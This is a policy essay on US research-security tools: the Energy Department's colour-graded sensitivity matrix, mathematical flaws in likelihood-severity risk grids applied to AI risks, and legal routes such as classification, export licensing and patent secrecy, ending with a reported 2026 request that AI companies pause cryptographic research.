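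The AI section no longer has an entry for biometrics. Data poisoning and attacks on models have moved into the guidance, under which research on a particular technique is most likely green. A complete security system close to deployment or sale should be yellow or red to the extent that the work reveals what the system can do. The vulnerability-finding system that did so badly against the Wassenaar criteria would probably be graded the same way, with its separate algorithms green and the assembled product yellow or red. Reviewers would be protecting the product's commercial value and secrets, and would give little weight to the harm its exploits might do to other people's software.

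### Three invented projects

At Berkeley Lab, a scientist planning new work asks the division director for an initial grade, and the director brings in a subject expert if necessary. According to the lab's *Research Data Security*, staff also check the matrix when they draft research agreements, take on new people or plan official travel to a country of risk. Most research at the lab is not restricted. The three projects below are imaginary, but the matrix entries come from the 2026 version.

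**A faster training method.** A team has written a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. It cuts training time by 15 per cent on public image collections. The reviewer finds that no secrecy or export rules already cover the work. The data are graded green because they are public.

The algorithm entry is harder to apply. It grades a method yellow if the method is "applicable to" yellow data and likely to bring savings of significant economic interest. A general optimizer is applicable to almost anything, so its grade depends on the size of the saving. The department's guiding principle is that steady, expected progress should happen in public because the whole field then moves faster. A 15 per cent saving seems to fit that description, so the reviewer grades the project green, though a company with a very large training bill might consider the saving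 economically significant. The same entry would support a yellow grade if the saving were tenfold.

A team trains a surrogate model on published measurements of commercial cells to predict how a change in electrode recipe affects the energy a cell can store. The purpose is to understand the chemistry. This work is green under both the battery and surrogate-model entries in the matrix.

A year later the team adds results from its own experimental cells. The cells are tiny, with a capacity below 50 milliamp-hours, but they perform about as well as the best commercial cells and hold up over 300 charging cycles. Under the entry for transport batteries, the experiments are therefore yellow. The model now approximates yellow experiments, so it becomes yellow too, even though its code hasn't changed.

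The weak point in this case is that the reviewer has to notice the new data. A laboratory that grades projects only when they start would miss the change. Once the project is graded yellow, the team must plan how to protect its results and how to move colleagues from countries of risk to other projects if the work is later graded red. Until then, those colleagues can stay.

A seed company lends a laboratory the genomes and field results of maize lines it has not yet put on sale, and the team wants to build a model that predicts yield from genes. Two passages point to different grades for this work. The entry on AI in biology grades validating models and datasets on elite commercial plants yellow. The background notes grade work on unreleased elite lines red, because a thief with the seeds or their digital genomes could start growing the crop at once.

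Red is the better reading here because the lines are unreleased and ready to plant. The training-data rule then makes the model red too. The withheld column, which a real reviewer would have, might lead to a different rating.

Now suppose that a Chinese postdoctoral researcher asks to join the third project. The request has to pass through an enhanced review:

1. The laboratory and the head of the department's local field office confirm that the work is restricted. If the head of the field office doesn't agree to continue, the request ends there.
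2. The laboratory writes a justification that explains how the access would benefit the United States.
3. The department's intelligence office vets the researcher. The department recommends sending in the request 45 days before the planned start.
4. An under secretary, or someone that official designates, makes the final decision.

The same researcher could avoid this review by applying to do research under a user agreement at many of the department's shared scientific facilities, because the department exempts such requests from the matrix. The exemption is large. Tilden testified that the department's science laboratories host thousands of visiting researchers at these facilities. It doesn't extend to the three nuclear-weapons laboratories, where a separate law bars Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean citizens from non-public areas unless they have a waiver. Ison reported that only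 three people had received one.

Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* also lists restricted (red) matrix topics among the subjects that require a review before any non-US citizen starts work. Inventors doing red research may not report an invention through the lab's ordinary online form and must instead request access to a controlled drive, which can take five business days.

### "Order of magnitude" against watt-hours

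An "order of magnitude" normally means a factor of ten. In the AI section, the department deliberately leaves its meaning to reviewers, reasoning that doubling performance might be a breakthrough in one area while another needs a tenfold gain. This flexibility reflects real differences between areas, but it gives scientists little help in predicting the grade. Several entries also depend on the improvement reviewers expect, so reviewers have to forecast a result and then judge how significant it would be.

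The battery section is much more specific. In 2022 it rated as yellow a cathode that might store more than 200 milliamp-hours per gram, or a manufacturing method that could bring cells below $80 per kilowatt-hour. But fixed figures go out of date. By 2026 the department put the cost of a standard low-cost cell at $82 per kilowatt-hour, so the once ambitious $80 target was close to the cost of an ordinary product.

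The department has therefore replaced most of the fixed figures with comparisons to the state of the art. For high-energy cells, the reference values are currently 320 watt-hours per kilogram and 1,000 cycles with less than 20 per cent of capacity lost. The department plans to update these values every year without altering the rule for changing colour. An AI entry could similarly use a threshold that rose as the best openly available models improved, so that it would not become obsolete within months. But while the department can get its battery values by calculating performance and testing commercial cells, a comparable figure for AI would need an agreed test of the capabilities that matter.

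Numerical criteria can contain drafting errors too. The yellow entry for transport batteries specifies "<80 percent capacity fade" over 300 cycles. Taken literally, this would allow a cell that had lost three-quarters of its capacity to pass. The drafters probably meant that a cell should keep at least 80 per cent. The battery section also defines the step to red in two ways. One paragraph requires a mature technology to beat the state of the art on at least one measure, while another requires it only to approach the state of the art. A team with an excellent but not record-breaking cell would get a different grade depending on which paragraph its reviewer read. Experts may overrule the battery table, so its figures only guide their judgement.

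### Whether the annual updates happened

In December 2022, the department wrote that it expected to update the matrix annually. Its record lists revisions in 2024, 2025 and April 2026, but none in 2023. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires the department to evaluate such tools annually and update them "as needed", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The lack of a 2023 revision did not necessarily breach the law, since officials may have reviewed the matrix and found nothing to change, though that would have been surprising given how quickly AI was advancing that year.

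A committee of the laboratories' chief research officers revises the matrix with the department. It has concentrated on one field at a time, starting with biotechnology in 2022, then quantum technology in 2024 and AI in 2025. The AI entries from 2022 therefore stayed in use for more than two years before the committee gave them priority.

The quantum section is an example of a useful revision. After the US introduced new export controls on quantum computers in September 2024, the committee removed the entries that duplicated them and tried to align its own boundaries with the new rules. It also dropped a separate section on quantum materials because it concluded that no basic materials research was inherently yellow or red. The committee revised other parts more lightly. The 2026 version still has a sentence from 2022 saying that quantum research has grown explosively "in the last five years".

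The department has also promised to consider new fields at each review. *Research Security at Department of Energy Labs* (Sherin, 2020) listed the same six fields in November 2020, so the department has added none in more than five years.

### The Defense Department grades people's ties

The Defense Department, now renamed the Department of War, uses a matrix to grade researchers' foreign connections instead of the technology. Its officials apply it to proposals for fundamental research, mostly from universities. The department first published the matrix in June 2023 and has updated it every year since, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*.

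The current version, from the Department of War (2026), has four factors: foreign talent-recruitment programmes, sources of funding, patents, and ties to organisations on US government blacklists. Depending on what reviewers find, funding is prohibited, allowed with safeguards, or allowed without them. A researcher currently in a "malign" recruitment programme cannot receive the money, but one who took Chinese funding within the past five years can, though only with safeguards. The subject of the research does not affect the outcome. A mathematician with a blacklisted co-author needs safeguards for even the most abstract project, while a colleague with no such ties could propose advanced machine learning and need none.

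Such a matrix is easier to apply consistently, because officials can look up a patent filing or a name on a list. But it can miss sensitive work by people with clean records, which the Energy Department's colour grades are meant to catch.

The Energy Department has no equivalent matrix for its university grants. In *Containment Breach*, the House Select Committee on China criticised the department's grant-vetting office for lacking a matrix comparable to the Defense Department's, and objected to the separate vetting of laboratories and universities. The committee found about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged the department's support and involved Chinese institutions, roughly half of them tied to China's defence research and industry. These figures don't show how much of the work was sensitive, because the committee counted partners and did not grade the research by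 colour.

Ison told Congress in July 2026 that grant reviewers consider both a researcher's foreign ties and the sensitivity of the technology. He said the department was reviewing its whole approach to research security after the committee's report, but did not say whether grants would get their own matrix.

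## Scoring likelihood and harm on a grid, and the errors this produces

The Energy Department's matrix is a table of graded topics, but most organisations use "risk matrix" to mean a grid with likelihood along one side and severity of harm along the other. An item's colour depends on where the two estimates meet. Because the estimates are forecasts, two reviewers can agree on exactly what a technology does and still put it in different cells.

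The grid is based on a definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition is common in product-safety standards, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to AI. Some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, also lets developers report a risk as a cell in a grid. They can describe the cell in words, such as an "unlikely" event with "high" impact, or in ranges of percentages and euros.

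### Scoring an AI capability

Suppose an agency wants to score the vulnerability-finding system that met the criteria about danger but few of those about control. Only events have a likelihood, so officials first have to turn the system's ability to find software flaws into a scenario, such as a criminal group using it to break into the software of several hospitals and halt treatment there within a year. They then estimate how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do, and look up the colour in a grid like this invented one.

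| Chance within a year | Damage under $10 million | $10 million to $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 1% to 10% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Under 1% | Green | Green | Yellow |

If the officials put the chance at 4 per cent and the damage at $300 million, the scenario is yellow. If they also wrote scenarios for banks, power companies and water suppliers with the same figures, all four would be yellow. But if the attacks are independent, a single scenario covering an attack on any of the four would have a chance of about 15 per cent and would be red. Before it compares two technologies, the agency therefore needs a rule about how broad a scenario should be.

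Estimates of likelihood and harm are harder to defend for AI than for older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI practice with US aviation guidance, which limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger safeguards. These thresholds often leave out who the attackers are and what else they need. An attack depends on those factors too, so if a model writes a working exploit in 60 per cent of tests, that rate is not the probability of an attack.

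Officials also have to decide what to compare the system with. Developers' baselines include human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model and a competitor's model. If a new model is acceptable whenever it is about as risky as its rivals, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate scheme at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Staff give a hazard up to four points each for likelihood, severity and observability (how hard it is to detect and predict), then multiply the three scores, for a maximum of 64. In the company's sample entry, a disinformation hazard scores 49. The score falls to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit request rates and watermark the output.

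The entry is only a template, and it shows three controls reducing a risk score from 49 to 5. No combination of the permitted scores gives 49, because the possible results jump from 48 to 64. Even from 48, the three controls can reach 5 only if the prompt filter lowers likelihood from the highest level to the lowest. Severity is the sum of duration and speed of onset, with no separate score for how many people the hazard hurts. A reader could easily mistake the drop from 49 to 5 for a measurement.

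### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. Hazards in the same cell get the same grade even if one is far worse than the other, and a lesser hazard can be graded above a worse one.

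A two-by-two grid is enough to produce the second error. Likelihood and harm both run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the worst harm on the scale, and the grid divides each into low and high at 0.5. Items high on both are red, items high on only one are yellow, and the rest are green. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by harm.

| Item | Likelihood | Harm | Expected harm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
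| A | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.49 | Yellow |
| B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | Red |

B gets the higher grade even though A's expected harm is almost twice as large. An agency with the staff to control only one of them would choose B. Better intelligence would not help, because the estimates are already exact and the grid causes the whole error.

Cox's most serious result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Suppose that an item's likelihood and harm always add up to 0.75. An item with a likelihood of 0.65 and a harm of 0.10 is yellow, because one value is above 0.5, and its expected harm is 0.065. An item with a likelihood of 0.40 and a harm of 0.35 is green, but its expected harm is 0.14. The matrix ranks every yellow item on this line above every green one, even though the yellow items all have an expected harm below 0.125 and the green items all have at least 0.125. Random guessing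 would order about half the pairs correctly, which is why Cox called such a matrix "worse than useless".

Real risks don't fall on such a neat line, and a real grid may do better. But the general pattern appears in AI, where petty fraud is common and the disasters that most worry officials are rare. Six years after Cox published this result, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little practical uptake of it in public-health writing.

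Cox also worked out what a grid would need in order to avoid the worst mistakes. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a management blog, explains his three conditions:

- Every item in a red cell must have a higher expected harm than every item in a green cell.
- A gradual rise in likelihood and harm must not take an item straight from green to red without an intermediate colour.
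- Items with equal expected harm should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends, because no grid can manage this everywhere.

The third condition has to be partial because a grid's cells have horizontal and vertical edges, while points with equal expected harm form a downward-sloping curve. The curve therefore passes through cells of different colours.

The invented grid for the hospital attack fails the first condition, although it looks reasonable. It rates an 11 per cent chance of $11 million in damage red and a 0.9 per cent chance of $900 million green, even though the expected loss is about $1.2 million in the first case and $8.1 million in the second.

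Only one colouring passes all the tests for an evenly split grid with three rows, three columns and three colours. The whole low-likelihood row and the whole low-harm column are green, the cell for high likelihood and high harm is red, and the other three are yellow. A security agency would find this hard to accept because a 30 per cent chance of the worst harm on the scale would be green. The grid could still rank a yellow item below a less harmful red one, because the first condition compares only red with green.

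Officials can reasonably reply that a catastrophe deserves more weight than its expected harm gives it. Cox's conditions define risk as likelihood multiplied by harm, and Eight to Late concedes that people usually adopt this formula without justifying it. An agency may deliberately colour the cell for rare catastrophes red, but it then has to state how much extra weight it gives them, or nobody can check whether the other cells follow the same policy.

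### Range compression and arbitrary scales

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found further problems in 30 oil and gas industry papers that recommended and demonstrated risk matrices. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their work in the petroleum-engineering magazine JPT, gives an example of *range compression*, where one category covers losses of very different sizes. If the top category starts at $20 million, a loss of that size gets the same score as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost after the Macondo oil-well blowout. If the top category for AI started at $1 billion, an expensive wave of ransomware would likewise get the same score as the collapse of a country's payment system.

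When scores are multiplied, the ranking can also depend on whether a high score means high or low risk. In 25 of the papers it meant high risk, and in the other five it meant low risk. Suppose one hazard has the highest of five likelihoods and the lowest of five harms, and another has the second-lowest likelihood and the middle harm. If high scores mean high risk, the hazards score 5 × 1 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the second ranks as worse. If low scores mean high risk, they score 1 × 5 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12, so the first ranks as worse.

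Thomas and his co-authors also varied the width of the categories and found that, in most arrangements, a small change could reorder the risks. The underlying fault is that these scores are ordinal, so they show the order of the risks but not the distances between them. A severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 2, so the product of two such scores has no clear meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with numerical ranges and probability distributions.

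### Adversaries who respond

All these errors would occur even if likelihood were fixed, as it roughly is for floods. It is less fixed when the danger comes from people who respond to what the defender does. Cox made this argument in a separate paper, *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), about the formula that American agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists.

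Suppose an agency expects ten attacks next year, nine with tool X that cause $10 million of damage each and one with tool Y that causes $8 million. The expected loss is $98 million, and a grid would rank X far above Y. Blocking X would save $90 million if the attackers who use it gave up, but only $18 million if they all switched to Y, because ten attacks with Y would still cause $80 million of damage. Controls on AI models are prone to this problem because foreign open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

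Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the least damage. *On the Concept and Definition of Terrorism Risk* advises analysts to use the older definitions, based only on probability and consequence, "cautiously or not at all".

Ezell et al., in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defend probability estimates for terrorism while admitting their limits, and want analysts to test several methods side by side. That seems more practical for an agency than relying on a two-level model, which requires a fair idea of what attackers want and know. Officials may have no better evidence on that than on likelihood. They can at least score each scenario twice, once under current conditions and once assuming the proposed control is in force and attackers have had six months to adapt.

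### The case for keeping the grid

A grid takes minutes to fill in, and lawyers, engineers and ministers can all read it. *The risk matrix approach*, a paper on medical guidelines, defends it as a concise way to weigh an outcome's likelihood and severity together, and uses five rows and five columns to get finer distinctions. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reported that when Bratvold presented the oil-industry criticisms at a conference, practitioners answered that matrices were good communication tools. He replied that using them meant "we are having the wrong conversation".

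Risk matrices provide less of a shared language than they appear to. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, says the structure of matrices should make assessments more consistent and easier to follow. It also cites research by Bull and Watt, who found that different people evaluated risk matrices in vastly different ways. Two officials who call an attack "unlikely" may disagree without realising it, because one means a 1 per cent chance and the other means 20 per cent.

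Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. This doesn't prove that matrices lead to worse decisions than unaided discussion. An agency could sensibly use a matrix to cut a hundred candidate technologies to ten, if it also reviewed any technology that could cause a catastrophe, whatever its colour on the grid. It should then choose among the ten using the estimates of likelihood and harm behind the colours.

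Recent criticism of AI risk management is harsher. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) argues that untrained risk managers are turning the field into a "checklist placebo" by requiring heat maps and symmetric matrices. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, finds current methods too weak to support rigorous, measurable thresholds. But dropping the grid doesn't by itself produce numerical estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for relying on "plausible" threats and severe harm without explicitly estimating the probability or size of either.

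### Repairs

The simplest fix is to replace words with quantities, as the EU code allows. A range of 1 to 10 per cent means the same to everyone, and people can later compare it with what happened. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) does this for natural-hazard warnings, linking the matrix to probabilistic forecasts and adding a consistent way to evaluate the results. Numbers on the axes do not fix the errors at the cell boundaries, which affected items A and B even though both had exact numbers. To avoid those errors, the agency has to keep the original estimates beside the colour and rank items by those estimates.

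More calculation can also make a score look more precise than the evidence supports. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, combines likelihood and impact with five other factors and simulates the uncertainty. One vulnerability scores 0.512 with a standard deviation of 0.013, and another scores 0.543. The small standard deviation results from probability distributions that the designers chose, so it is weak evidence that the second vulnerability is worse.

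Scoring several criteria separately avoids some of these errors. Risk-management standards do not require a single number, and an official deciding whether to list a technology needs to see its danger separately from its foreign availability or the chance of enforcing a control. Multiplying the scores would let a low score on one criterion hide a high score on another. If the agency must have a total, multi-criteria decision analysis requires it to state a weight for each criterion, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that such techniques remain largely untested on the most advanced models.

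Where there is little historical data, agencies can use **structured expert elicitation**, which collects experts' estimates by a fixed procedure. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk on five levels of severity. The researchers warn that their experts were not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. They also think security harms may be easier to picture at each severity level than slow social change, which could distort comparisons between the two. An agency could reduce the first problem by including forecasters whose past predictions have been scored for accuracy.

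Experts tend to give more useful answers about steps than about whole disasters. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) provides a workbook for dividing a scenario into steps and grading likelihood on nine levels. In the hospital attack, a group might need to obtain the model, produce a working exploit and get past the hospital's defences. If each step has a one-in-two chance of success and the steps are independent, the attack has a one-in-eight chance. If any group able to manage the first step would almost certainly manage the others, the chance is close to one in two. The workbook therefore has assessors consider how the steps depend on each other and how often attackers get an opportunity.

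It also has them record their reasons: the main assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how far the estimate would move if an assumption changed. A colour in a grid preserves none of this. If the hospital estimate assumed that only one company's model could write the exploit, next year's reviewer would know from the record to check that first.

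## Choosing between secrecy, licensing and research restrictions

An agency that has judged a capability dangerous still has to decide whether and how to restrict it, and estimates of likelihood and harm aren't enough to make that decision. The research findings may belong to a private company or already be on a public website, and the people who need them most urgently may be defenders trying to repair vulnerable systems. The agency has four broad options, ranging from leaving the work open to making it secret.

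| Option | Legal test | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it open | None | Attackers can read it as soon as defenders can | Defenders don't repair the affected systems in time |
| Limit who may work on it | The government must run or pay for the work, or have some other legal hold on the researchers | Projects lose foreign specialists | The excluded people do the same work elsewhere |
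| License exports | The item must fall under the export rules and need a licence for its destination or recipient | Sales and hiring slow down | Someone publishes it, or a foreign team finds it independently |
| Make it secret | One of three sets of secrecy rules must apply | Most defenders can't see it and outside experts can't check it | It leaks, or someone else rediscovers it |

An agency might also try to stop the research, which can do more damage than secrecy. Officials can still use a classified finding to protect their own systems. If they stop the research, they may never learn of a weakness that a foreign laboratory finds a few months later.

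### The lighter options

A finding can remain unrestricted even if its publication is delayed. Security researchers often tell the maintainers of an affected system first, give them time to repair it, and then publish. If no working system is affected, there is little reason to wait. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described weaknesses in a proposed signature scheme and in a cut-down research version of a common cipher. The company published because neither result affected any system in use.

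An agency can easily limit who works on a subject in its own laboratories, as the Energy Department does with its red grade, and it can attach conditions to the research it funds. It has no comparable general power over privately funded research. The government requires security clearances for company employees who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News.

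Export licensing applies to private companies. Besides setting numerical thresholds for chips and models, the US control list covers systems designed to defeat encryption and the technology for developing them. A company with an unpublished code-breaking method might therefore need a licence to explain it to a foreign employee, though generally not to publish it.

The exemption for fundamental research applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on the work for proprietary or national-security reasons. A company that agrees to withhold a result at the government's request may therefore lose the exemption and need licences for its own foreign staff.

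Licensing has also worked poorly for mathematics. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a license. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, exported its source code as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. The government largely gave up these controls by 2000.

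### What an official needs in order to classify

President Barack Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set four conditions for making information secret:

1. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision.
2. The government must own the information, have produced it or had it produced, or control it.
3. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories.
4. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

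The size of the expected damage determines the level: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

Most sensitive AI findings would meet the subject condition, since the categories include cryptology, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Officials can usually describe the damage without difficulty, too. But the condition on ownership and control protects private companies. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, so officials can't gain control of a company's discovery just by deciding that it is dangerous.

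Private work can still come under the order through a contract or grant. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An agency can also classify its own analysis of a company's finding, or the results of its own secret tests of a model. The company's original notes would remain unclassified, but employees with clearances could not repeat what the government had told them.

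Under one provision, an official may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the ordinary conditions for classification. An AI model that assembles a dangerous method from public papers produces a similar compilation. But the provision doesn't apply when a company's model does this for the company itself, because the government neither owns nor controls the result.

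The order also gives basic science some protection. Officials must not classify basic research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This rule would cover most work on how neural networks learn, but it offers weak protection to a mathematician who studies ciphers, because cryptology is one of the listed subjects. Officials also must not classify information to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment or delay the release of something that needs no protection. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify information, they must not classify it. None of these rules gives an outsider a right to sue. People with authorised access may challenge a decision and appeal to an interagency panel, but a researcher without access may not know that a decision exists.

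Every classified document must carry the name or identifier of the person who classified it, a reason, and a date or event for its release. If officials can't set an earlier date, the period is normally ten years and can be up to 25. Because ten years is a very long time in AI, tying release to an event suits AI findings better. For example, an agency could classify its knowledge of a flaw until operators had replaced the affected systems.

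Secrecy causes problems even when it works. Cleared specialists are scarce, foreign colleagues have to leave the project, and the engineers who could repair a civilian system may have no way of learning what is wrong with it. Agencies also tend to classify too much, which led Congress to pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 (discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*). A leak doesn't automatically declassify information, so government staff may have to keep protecting something that anyone can read online.

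### Nuclear information and patent applications

Two statutes allow secrecy without government ownership, each for a narrow kind of information.

The Atomic Energy Act covers *Restricted Data*, defined as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. These data are secret from the moment they exist, whoever produced them, so lawyers often call them "born secret". They stay secret until the Energy Department removes them from the category, which it can do when publication would pose no undue risk. The definition has no exception for private research or for text that a model generates. The law may therefore already restrict a plausible weapon design produced by a laboratory's model, even if the model learned only from public sources.

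The courts have never fully settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had put together from unclassified sources. The government had the country's strongest secrecy law on its side, but it dropped the case later that year after a newspaper published similar information, and the article appeared.

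Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office shows patent applications that might be sensitive to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it each year for as long as the agency says the national interest requires it. In wartime or a declared national emergency, an order can run longer without renewal. An inventor who violates an order by disclosing the invention can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal an order to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for their losses.

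About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in 2022, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. Most were renewals of earlier orders, so secrecy often lasts longer than the one-year limit on each order.

Secrecy orders can come too late. In early 1987, at the Army's request, the US patent office imposed a secrecy order on a method for proving identity that the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir and two colleagues had devised. They had already presented the work in public, at home and abroad, and the office withdrew the order within weeks.

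The Act is of little use for restricting AI findings because it applies only when an inventor files a patent application. A company can instead keep a training method as a trade secret, and a mathematical result on its own is generally not patentable.

### What NSDD-189 means for a private laboratory

President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science. The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report such research when it is unclassified, except as a statute provides.

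This policy deliberately makes officials choose between classifying a university paper and leaving it unrestricted. They can't mark an unclassified paper "sensitive" and ask its authors to keep it from foreigners. The Energy Department's yellow and red grades are hard to reconcile with the directive, and how well they fit depends heavily on whether the graded work counts as fundamental research.

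NSDD-189 usually does not cover an unpublished finding from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work and its rule on restrictions applies to federally funded work. In such cases, the directive neither protects the company from a government request to withhold the finding nor gives the government power to enforce that request. The company's protection comes instead from the First Amendment, under which courts are very reluctant to let officials block a publication in advance.

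### Voluntary review of cryptography around 1980

Cryptography has tested these rules before. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications. It had little competition from universities until the 1970s, when academic researchers began publishing encryption methods that anyone could use. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society in a letter that some publications might violate the arms-export rules. The next year the Patent Office put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. It lifted both orders within months after protests.

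Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. The group considered giving the agency legal power over publication, but in 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes or a delay. An advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

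Some researchers sent papers to the NSA for voluntary review, and the agency asked for few changes, but the arrangement became less important as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA urged Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption software by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Voluntary review probably helped the agency learn what academics were working on, and it avoided a court case that the agency might have lost. But it could not keep a result secret once several people outside the government had a copy and one of them objected to the secrecy.

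### The request of late 2026

The reported request to AI companies in 2026 went further than Inman's scheme because it covered research as well as publication. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces it to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

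Accounts differ on whether all three companies paused. Geo News cites two unnamed people who said they had, with Anthropic in a "holding pattern" since October and Google at a near standstill since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had complied. The NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release and announced no pause. They had reported the findings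 to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

None of the secrecy rules clearly lets the government order such a pause. Cryptology is a listed subject under Obama's order and the damage is easy to describe, but the companies found the weaknesses with their own models. Unless they were working under a government contract, the findings don't meet the order's ownership condition. The findings aren't nuclear, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies only if someone files for a patent. Export rules could restrict what foreign employees learn, but they don't stop an American team from doing mathematics. Commerce could try an individual order like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but that would raise the same doubts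 about its authority. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) also reported that the agency's legal authority was unclear.

That may explain why the government asked. A request is quick and can cover a case the law did not foresee. But it carries none of the obligations of classification, such as naming an official, giving a written reason, setting an expiry date and providing a route of appeal. VandeHei thought the cooperation sensible but still compared the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

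The NSA has also shared proposed rules with the companies, according to the Reuters story. The rules would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do with the models, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their work and bar them from it.

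Democracy Now! reported that the restrictions on commercial models would also cut off academic researchers' access to AI tools for encryption research. A federally funded professor could then be unable to do the work, even with every freedom that NSDD-189 promises, because the supplier had switched off the necessary tool.

### Whether slowing the research makes sense

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only because it has survived serious attempts to break it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports coordination between laboratories and security agencies, and time to repair deployed systems before details are published. But she objects to slowing legitimate research. She doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies, so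 she argues that a slowdown would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

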